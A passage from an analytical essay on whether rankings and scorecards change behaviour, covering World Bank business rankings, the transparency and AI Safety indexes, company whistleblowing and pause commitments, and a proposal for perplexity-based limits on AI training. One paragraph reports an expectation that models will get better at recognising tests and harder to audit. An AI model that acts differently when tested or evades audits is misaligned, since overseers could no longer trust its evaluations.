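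This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the UN considers Zimbabwean lives almost worthless. It doesn't justify a figure as low as 50 cents, which comes mainly from where the UN put the floor. It also doesn't remove the incentive for a finance minister who has promised to raise the country's index to choose growth over clinics. There is no good evidence that any government neglected health for this reason, so Ravallion identified a bad incentive rather than a proven harm. But few readers of the index could have known about this incentive, just as few readers of a safety grade will work out how much each domain counts.

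### What the numbers achieved

Defenders of numerical targets can point to results. The UN's *Millennium Development Goals Report 2015* found that primary enrolment in sub-Saharan Africa rose by 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2015, after rising by eight points in the 1990s. In *Change of Pace* (2018), John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen compared progress under the goals with earlier trends and estimated that faster progress had saved at least 21 million lives. Like the comparison of business reforms before and after 2006, these comparisons cannot prove that the goals caused the improvement, because large new health programmes and strong economic growth began in the same period. Supporters would reply that the goals helped to raise money for those programmes.

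Targets also made failure harder to hide. Governments had promised to cut maternal mortality by three-quarters between 1990 and 2015, but it fell by only 45%. If they had promised only to "improve maternal health", they could have called that large fall a success. Because the target was a number, campaigners could name the countries furthest behind and ask their governments why.

The law school ranking similarly helped applicants. A student with no lawyers in the family could use it to compare schools without relying on the schools' brochures. An unranked table of facts could also have informed applicants, but it would probably have attracted fewer readers and put less pressure on schools to disclose anything.

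The same argument arose over Doing Business long before the scandal. In 2013, a review panel told the Bank that whether to keep the overall ranking was its most important decision about the report, according to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*. The panel expected that dropping the ranking would reduce the report's influence in the short term but might draw attention to the underlying issues in the long term. The Cato Institute's *Doing Business under Fire* called the proposal to drop it a "grave mistake" because the ranking was a focal point for governments that wanted to reform, though it accepted that there is no objective way to weight the indicators. The Bank's management kept the ranking.

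Both sides had a point. The simple rank attracted ministers' attention but also made it worthwhile for them to lobby the Bank, and nobody has found a reliable way to get the attention without the lobbying.

### Business Ready and the other remedies

The Bank has since tried a version of what the panel proposed. Its replacement for Doing Business, Business Ready (B-READY), started in 2024 with 50 economies. The latest edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), came out in late December 2025 and covers 101. The Bank promised a full edition on 164 economies by the end of 2026.

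Business Ready gives each economy separate scores, with no overall score or rank. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these scores cover the economy's regulations, its public services and how easily companies can operate in practice, along with ten topics such as taxation and labour. For each score, the Bank divides economies into five groups of equal size.

Grouping makes small manipulations less rewarding. Doing Business ranked 190 economies in 2018, so five equal groups would have had 38 members each. China would have been in the middle group, from 77th to 114th, whether it ranked 78th or 85th, so the Bank's managers would have gained nothing by changing its data. But a country just below a boundary would still have much to gain from a fraction of a point.

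Removing the official rank has not stopped people from making their own. The head of the Philippines' anti-red tape agency announced that his country had "placed 53rd out of 101 economies", according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* printed top-ten lists by topic. Several charts in the Bank's own report order economies by the average of their three main scores, which makes an overall comparison easy. Removing the official rank may still help, because officials have less reason to lobby over a rank that the Bank does not publish.

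The Bank also changed what it measures. Doing Business mostly rewarded cheaper and simpler rules, while Business Ready gives separate points for benefits to society, such as workers' welfare and environmental protection, so a government has less to gain from abolishing a useful safeguard. Because formal rules had proved a poor guide to companies' experience, the new project also surveys companies directly. The 2025 edition used answers from 58,000 companies and almost 5,000 local experts.

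It is much harder to distort a survey of hundreds of companies than to reinterpret one law. The surveys are slow to show change, because the Bank repeats them in each economy only every three years. This will frustrate a minister who wants a quick success, which may be an advantage. The expert questionnaires are easier to manipulate. Usually three to five people answer each one, and the Bank takes the median. If five experts say that a permit takes 5, 6, 7, 8 and 60 days, the result is 7, so the one extreme answer doesn't distort it. But a government that could influence three of the five could set the result. The Bank tries to prevent this by screening experts for independence, and it uses governments' own answers only as a check.

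All of the detailed data are public, along with tools for reproducing the results. Publication has a mixed record as a remedy. Ravallion could find the trade-off in the Human Development Index because the UN published its formula and data. But outsiders would have struggled to spot the changes to China's score, because the altered figures were plausible and the published calculations would have been arithmetically correct. Catching that kind of manipulation requires a record of who changed each figure, when and why. The Bank says its new system keeps such audit trails and limits who can alter the data, but the audit trails protect the report only if someone independent of its managers examines them.

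Sensitivity tests, which show how much results move when the makers change a weight or a data point, have a similar limit. A test of the 2018 ranking could have shown readers that a single point moved China about seven places, so the difference between 78th and 85th meant little. It could not have shown that anyone had altered the data. The makers also don't have to act on what a test shows. The UN lowered the income floor in its index but kept the multiplication that Ravallion had criticised.

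The Bank has not tried having an independent body produce the scores. Its Development Economics Vice-Presidency, which produced Doing Business, also produces Business Ready, and the Bank still intends the results to support its advisory work. Written rules and ethics staff should make it easier to refuse an improper order, but they don't remove the Bank's interest in good relations with the countries it scores. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank, complained in *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) that the Bank had designed the replacement without the independent evaluation that civil society groups had demanded.

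Independence from the rated parties would not be enough. Law schools do not own *U.S. News*, but they still found ways to improve their figures. In late 2022, Yale, Harvard and many other schools stopped giving the magazine data. In response, it reduced the weight of reputation and test scores and went on ranking the schools from public information. The schools still cared about their rank.

A simpler precaution is to stop using the indicator as a goal. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group concluded that global indicators like Doing Business can motivate governments and point to possible problems, but that the Bank should avoid making them explicit objectives of its reform projects. It had found that changes in the Doing Business indicators were not consistently linked to whether reforms took place. The Bank can follow this advice in its own projects, but it can't stop politicians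 from setting the ranking as a goal, as a president does by promising voters a place in the top 50.

Business Ready's safeguards have also faced little of the pressure that undermined its predecessor. Of the four countries whose data the Bank had to correct, only Azerbaijan appears in the editions published so far. The World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY* lists China and Saudi Arabia for the 2026 edition and the United Arab Emirates for 2027.

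## Do AI companies change when they are scored?

Governments and law schools changed their conduct, or sometimes only the figures they reported, once a ranking mattered enough to them. The AI reports are much newer. Only the Foundation Model Transparency Index, with three editions, and the AI Safety Index, with four, have scored the same companies often enough to show a trend.

### The rise in transparency in 2024

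The transparency index is the better documented of the two. The rise in its average score from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 is the best evidence so far that scoring can get AI companies to disclose more. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used the same 100 indicators as in 2023, so easier questions can't explain the rise. They asked 19 developers to fill in a report covering every indicator, and 14 agreed. These developers each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Eight developers took part in both years, and all of them improved, by an average of 19 points.

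The causal link is unusually direct here, because companies disclosed the information in reports they wrote at the index team's request. Some disclosures were easy to make, such as the statement by several companies that they used no human labour to create training data. Others were more substantial, including the first figures from several companies for the computing power behind their main models. Score gains also differed widely, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

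Bommasani and colleagues say only that the index "likely contributes" to such improvements, and that it is notoriously difficult to establish why companies change. They describe a stronger test from research on face recognition. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three commercial systems performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the same three systems and two that the first audit had left out. The first three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the other two had gaps about as large as those found in the first audit. Five systems are a very small sample, but the two added systems give some idea of what would have happened without the first audit.

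The same comparison is less favorable to the transparency index. In 2024, the eight returning developers and the six newcomers both averaged about 58, so having been scored before gave no visible advantage. The newcomers aren't a clean comparison group, because they had been able to read the first edition and they filled in the same report. Still, the result suggests that asking developers for a report had more effect than a previous bad score.

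### Why the fall in 2025 is hard to interpret

The average score fell to about 41 in 2025, but the indicators and the reporting also changed that year. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, the team reworked 36, and 55 were new. Only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, half as many as in 2024, so the team wrote reports for six others from public sources. The table shows the nine companies with scores in both years.

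| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
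| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

These nine companies averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The overall average fell by 17 points, so about two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored. Without Anthropic and Mistral, whose reports the team wrote, the average fell from 56 to 54. Harder indicators could explain a drop that small. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the typical company became more secretive. Meta's and IBM's results moved so far in opposite directions that the average doesn't describe either company.

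In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations: a company can reveal things that no outsider could find, and companies that decline to take part may be more secretive anyway. They compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a licence or a published change log. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of six, and the rest scored 3.5. The first group was more open, but this difference is much smaller than the one in overall scores, so authorship probably explains a good part of the overall gap.

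Companies could also raise their scores after the team sent them their initial results. The emails and meetings that followed added 9.7 points on average, almost a quarter of the final average, so a transparency score partly measures how much effort a company puts into the index.

Some companies did disclose less, regardless of how they were scored. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had reported the type and number of chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours. Wan and colleagues present these as examples, so the cases don't show how common such reversals were. Mistral's score fell partly because the company switched its main model from one that anyone can download to one it keeps closed.

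### Why the largest companies score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46 on the index in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, the index may keep a company from scoring far below its peers without making it try for the top score.

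Nobody has tested this idea, and there is a simpler explanation. Large companies earn points for detailed usage policies, which they have the staff to write, and lose points for keeping valuable information about their data and computing power secret. That combination would put them in the middle even if none of them had looked at the ranking. Not every company avoids the bottom, either. Midjourney and xAI finished there, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, so they have no score.

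In its report, Google explains why it forgoes some points. It argues that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and "bad actors" work out how it builds its models. A company that believes this, rightly or not, won't disclose those figures to gain one point out of 100.

IBM disclosed nearly all the information the index covers and scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what data went into a model before they build on it. IBM advertises its models as meeting this need. Demand from customers may therefore explain why IBM was willing to disclose so much, but the index clearly influenced how it did so, since almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the examples that the index team had sent out. Similarly, the Indian government's list of reforms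 matched the World Bank's indicators almost exactly.

The index also appears to have influenced what companies disclose about protecting their models from theft. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House had published nothing about this protection. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. Disclosure doesn't show that the measures work.

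### Safety grades over four editions

The AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as disclosure, so a rise in its grades would be more impressive. The table shows the index's overall scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
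| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The six companies that appear in all four editions had average scores of 1.25, 1.57, 1.74 and then 1.63. Most of the improvement came between the first two editions, when the institute also made its largest change to the indicators. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined.

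DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55 within a year, which gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. A company with no published safety framework is unlikely to have improved that much and then got that much worse. If scores can swing by about half a point without much change in conduct, only OpenAI and Meta have clearly improved since 2024, and Anthropic's gain of 0.53 is borderline. Letter grades make small changes look bigger. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C in the latest edition because its score fell by 0.03.

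Even where a company improved, the index is only one possible cause. Meta was the only company whose score rose in the latest edition. Future of Life Institute reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. Meta was also one of five companies that published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

Replies to the Future of Life Institute's survey are easier to connect with its index, since they have no other purpose. In December 2025, the institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba to complete the survey. Of the three, only Meta did so for the next edition. But xAI, which had taken part in every earlier edition, stopped answering, so the number of respondents stayed at five while the number of companies in the index rose from eight to nine.

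Nobody outside xAI knows why it stopped answering the survey. It had received no better than a D when it did answer, so it may have seen little to gain by continuing. Not answering also hurt it less than it might have, because the institute reused some of its answers from the previous survey. The threat of a bad grade gives a company no reason to cooperate if it expects one either way.

### How whistleblowing policies became public

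A whistleblowing policy explains how employees can report wrongdoing or danger and how the company will protect them. Publishing one is a small step that can be dated, so it is a good case in which to compare the index's influence with other possible causes. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded what each company had made public, and its later surveys and grading sheets show what changed.

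| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy public | Full policy public | Full policy public |
| Anthropic | Fragments public | Private policy, with a promise to publish more | Policy on breaches of its safety framework public |
| Google DeepMind | Fragments public | Google's code of conduct public | Google's code of conduct public |
| Meta | Fragments public | No survey answer | Fragments public, new procedures in preparation |
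| xAI | Details in survey only | Private policy | No public policy |
| Z.ai | None | Declined to answer | None |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | None | None, though a code of ethics mentions rules |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | None, though it states that it has one |

The categories are debatable in borderline cases. In the November survey, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but the institute doesn't count the code as a public whistleblowing policy.

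The index can't have prompted OpenAI to publish its policy, because OpenAI did so in October 2024, before the first edition came out. The obvious cause is press exposure. In May of that year, according to The Information, OpenAI faced a scandal for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports people who want to raise concerns about AI, also attributes the policy's publication to these revelations.

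Anthropic's decision is harder to explain because several pressures came within six months:

- **July 2025:** The institute's second edition recorded that only fragments of Anthropic's policy were public. On July 30, according to WIN (2025), a network of whistleblowing organisations, the AI Whistleblower Initiative launched a campaign for companies to publish their policies.
- **September 2025:** California adopted SB 53, a law on advanced AI that protects whistleblowers. Anthropic had endorsed it.
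- **November 2025:** Anthropic told the institute that it would share more "in the near future", as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records.
- **December 2025:** The institute publicised this promise in its third edition. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was preparing to publish, and by December 18 it had done so.

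The survey probably helped, because the company answered its direct question with a promise that outsiders could hold it to. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, not misconduct in general. Anthropic had already committed in that framework to a procedure for reporting breaches, and may have intended to publish it anyway.

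The new rules were at least as relevant. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, two weeks after Anthropic published its policy. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks, but not to publish a policy. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic signed, comes closer because it lists publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

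Google also signed the EU code, falls under SB 53, received grades from the institute and was a target of the campaign, yet it still has no published policy that the institute recognises. These pressures were therefore not enough, even together. They may have mattered at Anthropic because some people there already wanted to publish.

The campaign and the index weren't independent either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the institute's research on whistleblowing, and the campaign cited the institute's findings. An index may influence companies more by giving campaigners evidence than by shaming companies with a grade, but this also makes it impossible to cleanly separate the index's effect from the campaign's. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

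SB 53 has influenced Meta more visibly than the index has. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was preparing procedures for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the law's wording.

Published policies are also not necessarily better. The institute rated the policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and survey answers. Google scored 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic (5.7) and slightly more than OpenAI (5.4). None of the three earned any points for checking that its system works, for instance by tracking how many people report retaliation. Reviewers also found that companies' conduct didn't always match their policies. Meta's policy is reasonable on paper, but the company is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical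 memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

### Pause commitments that companies weakened

The strongest evidence against the index concerns a much more demanding promise, which several companies made in their safety frameworks, to pause development or release if a model approached a dangerous threshold and they lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. According to one reviewer, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

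These four companies score highest in the index, and the institute had been grading all of them since 2024. Their grades for safety frameworks barely reflect the retreat.

| Company | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade rose even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers gave it credit for a more detailed document, with clearer definitions and a role for outside reviewers, and this apparently outweighed the weaker promise. The grade might have risen further without the retreat, but a company that looked only at its grade would conclude that it could drop a demanding commitment and make up for it by writing a better document.

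The companies have a serious argument for conditional pledges. If one careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep isn't worth much. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in which leading companies in several countries stop together under rules each can verify. The institute objects that neither has said what would trigger such a pause or who would decide. In this episode, grading did not keep companies to a promise once they thought it would put them at a disadvantage.

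The index may still affect such decisions, since the companies might have retreated further without it. The commercial pressure was also exceptional. But anyone who claims the index restrains companies when safety is expensive needs evidence from other cases, and so far there is none.

### Which advice companies have followed

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute told each company how to improve its future score. Another way to test whether companies respond to scoring is to compare those recommendations with the next edition's evidence of what had happened by June 2026.

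| Advice | Companies | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the survey | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Meta did |
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None did |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None did |
| Make risk thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute repeated the advice to all three |
| Make outside evaluation more independent | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic committed to outside audits, but reviewers found no independent audit there or at Google DeepMind |
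| Lobby less against state safety laws | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Reviewers still described both as hostile at times |

Six months is a short time to redesign a safety framework, so the lack of progress on thresholds is less damning than it looks. The missing whistleblowing policies are harder to excuse, because a legal department could write them in a few weeks. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek answer mainly to Chinese regulators and customers, who may not care about the grade. That would fit the evidence from country rankings, which seem to change behavior only when the rated government cares about an audience that reads them.

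Across both indexes, companies have been most willing to fill in reports, answer questions and publish documents, which one department can usually do without delaying a product. These steps are useful because outsiders need to see a policy to criticise it, but they are also the easiest things for an index to count. There is no comparable evidence that scores have led a company to delay a model, run a test it would otherwise have skipped or give an outside body the power to stop a release. In the latest AI Safety Index, the best grade for existential safety rose only from a D to a D+.

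Some disclosures remain rare after three rounds of scoring. Companies earned just 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data in 2025, and copyright lawsuits give them a strong reason not to disclose more. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of this data, and has backed this with penalties since August 2026. Wan and colleagues believe that EU rules had little effect on their 2025 results, but expect the requirement to raise scores in later editions. If companies become more open about training data but not about subjects the law doesn't cover, such as what their models cost to build, the law will deserve more of the credit than the index.

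## Do the reports steer researchers and policymakers?

Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition of the transparency index contributed to "major AI policy efforts", and name the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. If they are right, the index may have done more to make companies transparent by influencing lawmakers than by giving them low scores.

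Influence can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of influence | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A minister quotes the AI Index's count of 362 incidents | The text of the speech |
| Setting an agenda | A committee opens an inquiry into AI companions after a report covers them | Dates that show the report came first, and less new attention to similar subjects it left out |
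| Changing a decision | A government adds a disclosure rule it would otherwise have omitted | Drafts from before and after the report, with records or interviews that rule out other causes |

Citations are the easiest evidence of a report's influence to find, but they are also the weakest. An official who already wants a rule will look for a figure to support it, and a famous annual report is a convenient source. Both sides of a debate can find figures in the AI Index. A supporter of regulation can quote the rise in incidents, while an opponent can quote Stanford HAI's finding that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. A report can also change a decision without being cited, for instance when an adviser reads it and passes on the argument.

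### Traces in legislation

The transparency index could have had only a limited influence on the EU AI Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that required developers of foundation models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The first edition of the index came out that October, so it can't have been the source of that idea. It could still have affected the details, because negotiators did not agree on the final text until December. The best evidence would be a requirement that is missing from the earlier drafts and closely follows the wording of an indicator. Without it, the claim that the index influenced the Act rests on the word of the people who made the index, who know the history well but also have a reason to see their own influence in it.

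The bill in Congress is closer to the index in both name and subject. Even if the index inspired the bill, it would only have set an agenda, since a bill binds nobody until Congress passes it.

The makers of a report can also influence a law through their other work. California's SB 53 opens with findings that endorse the principles of a state working group on frontier models. Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Alexander Wan, three of the people behind the transparency index, helped write the group's 2025 report. The law may well reflect what they know about corporate disclosure. It is hard to tell whether the index mattered, because they might have given the same advice without ever scoring a company.

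The influence of the *International AI Safety Report* is harder to trace because it makes no recommendations whose wording could later appear in a law. Governments also asked for the report, so a mention in the text of a later summit is little more than a courtesy. It would be stronger evidence if a government used one of the report's findings to justify something it had previously rejected. If officials use a distinctive phrase from the report, such as "evidence dilemma", that can help show that they have adopted its way of thinking, but not that they decided anything differently because of it.

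Asking people what influenced them is easy, and the AI Index already includes a similar survey of businesses. Stanford HAI reports that 60% of respondents named the EU's data protection law as an influence on their responsible AI practices, 36% named an international standard for managing AI, and 33% named the US government's risk framework. The question was about regulation, so the answers don't show whether an index or scorecard had any effect. A similar survey of legislators' staff could include the reports as possible answers. People are not always good judges of what changed their minds, but if hardly anyone named a report, it would be hard to claim that it had much influence.

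### Have researchers changed what they study?

The publication data give little sign of a large effect. Responsible AI's share of papers at general AI conferences has barely changed since 2019, although most of the main reports began after that. The share might have fallen without the reports, and a steady share could hide a shift from one safety topic to another. Still, it is some evidence against the view that the reports have drawn large numbers of researchers into the field.

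Benchmarks probably direct research more than annual reports like the AI Index do, because they give researchers something to improve. A doctoral student, for example, can spend a year getting models to lie less on MASK and publish the result. A summary report could add to this effect by making some benchmarks more prominent. The Future of Life Institute uses four sets of benchmark results in its grades, which gives companies a reason to care about those tests. To test whether this changes what companies do, researchers could compare how many developers published results on each benchmark before and after the institute adopted it, and check whether the number changed as much for similar benchmarks it left out.

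Changes in the reports' coverage allow a broader test. In 2026, Stanford HAI added human oversight to its dimensions of responsible AI, along with autonomy and environmental sustainability. Suppose that the number of papers on human oversight then rose from 100 to 150, while papers on comparable topics whose coverage had not changed rose from 200 to 260:

Expected papers on oversight = 100 × (260 / 200) = 130

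Difference = 150 / 130 − 1 = 15%

The 15% would be an estimate of the report's effect. The same method works for funding calls or parliamentary questions, which can respond faster than papers. The method includes topics that the change did not affect, whereas the study of the Doing Business ranking had no unranked countries for comparison.

Report makers often add a topic because interest in it is already growing, so researchers would need to check that the two groups had grown at similar rates in earlier years. Environmental sustainability would be a poor test case, because the AI Index added it in the same year that the *International AI Safety Report* dropped environmental impact. Few topics enter or leave a report in any one year, so chance could also produce a difference of 15%.

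An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A report's makers could list legislators' offices and research funders, send a short briefing to a randomly chosen half, and compare what the two halves asked about or funded over the following year. This would measure the effect of being sent a briefing, which is probably larger than the effect of a report that recipients have to find themselves.

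### Shared data and shared people

Two reports sometimes base the same conclusion on one measurement, and a policymaker who reads both may take the second as confirmation of the first. For example, the AI Index's chapter on responsible AI lists "AI companies grew less transparent this year" among its eight highlights, and cites the fall in the transparency index's average as evidence. That average was 40.69, although the summary by Wan and colleagues and Stanford HAI both give it as 40.

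The highlight also leaves out that most of the fall came from a change in which companies the team scored. Someone who reads only the AI Index's highlights would draw a firmer conclusion than the original data support.

The table shows some of the other connections.

| Data or person | Where they appear |
|---|---|
| HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark | AI Index and AI Safety Index |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks | The Center's own dashboard and the AI Safety Index |
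| Nestor Maslej | AI Index, transparency index and *International AI Safety Report* |
| Stuart Russell | Grades companies for the AI Safety Index and reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* |
| David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj | Grade companies for the AI Safety Index and belong to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* |

Ideas also spread between the reports. To justify grading companies on existential safety in its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute cites experts who consider planning for existential risk urgent. The only work it names is by Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and colleagues. The experts may be right, but readers who see existential risk featured in both reports shouldn't assume that two unconnected groups arrived at it separately.

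A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company has become safer or less safe, and each of two reports gets this right 80% of the time. Both conclude that the company has become safer. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is:

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

If one report repeats the other's data, the probability stays at 80%. Most pairs of reports are partly independent, since they share some evidence and each adds some of its own.

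Shared expertise has advantages. Few people know how to check a claim about a model's biological capabilities, and a panel chosen because its members had never worked together might know less. People who work on several reports can also apply lessons from one to the next, such as which definitions cause confusion. Any tie can be managed if readers know about it. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclose this, state that they had finalised all the scores before then, and had Bommasani independently review Klyman's contributions. Report makers could be equally open about connections to other reports by listing, beside each headline result, who first measured it and whether the same people worked on both reports.

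### OpenAI's case for perplexity

OpenAI, which several of these reports rate, proposed an indicator of its own in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen:

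L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity = e^L

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. L is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

OpenAI published values of L for its own models for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.2.

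Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI mainly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, improvements in text prediction should give warning of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for, which would be a real advantage over benchmarks. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit.

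He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He gives no figure or date for the first limit. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

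The question looks urgent because pretraining loss has recently been falling faster in the published figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to those figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the recent rate, a model with a loss of 0.80 would have a successor at 0.70 in less than eight months, compared with four and a half years at the earlier rate.

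That forecast depends on a narrow test, because OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but accepts is possible.

### Anthropic's objections

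Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he named three drawbacks to using loss as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of general ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

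| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The top three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

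This is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. It is weaker evidence against what Pachocki proposed, because he wrote of perplexity "and other measurements". He did not say what the other measurements should be, and the limit would depend heavily on them. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had a similar pretraining score, so very little of OpenAI's progress in that time would have counted toward a limit on loss.

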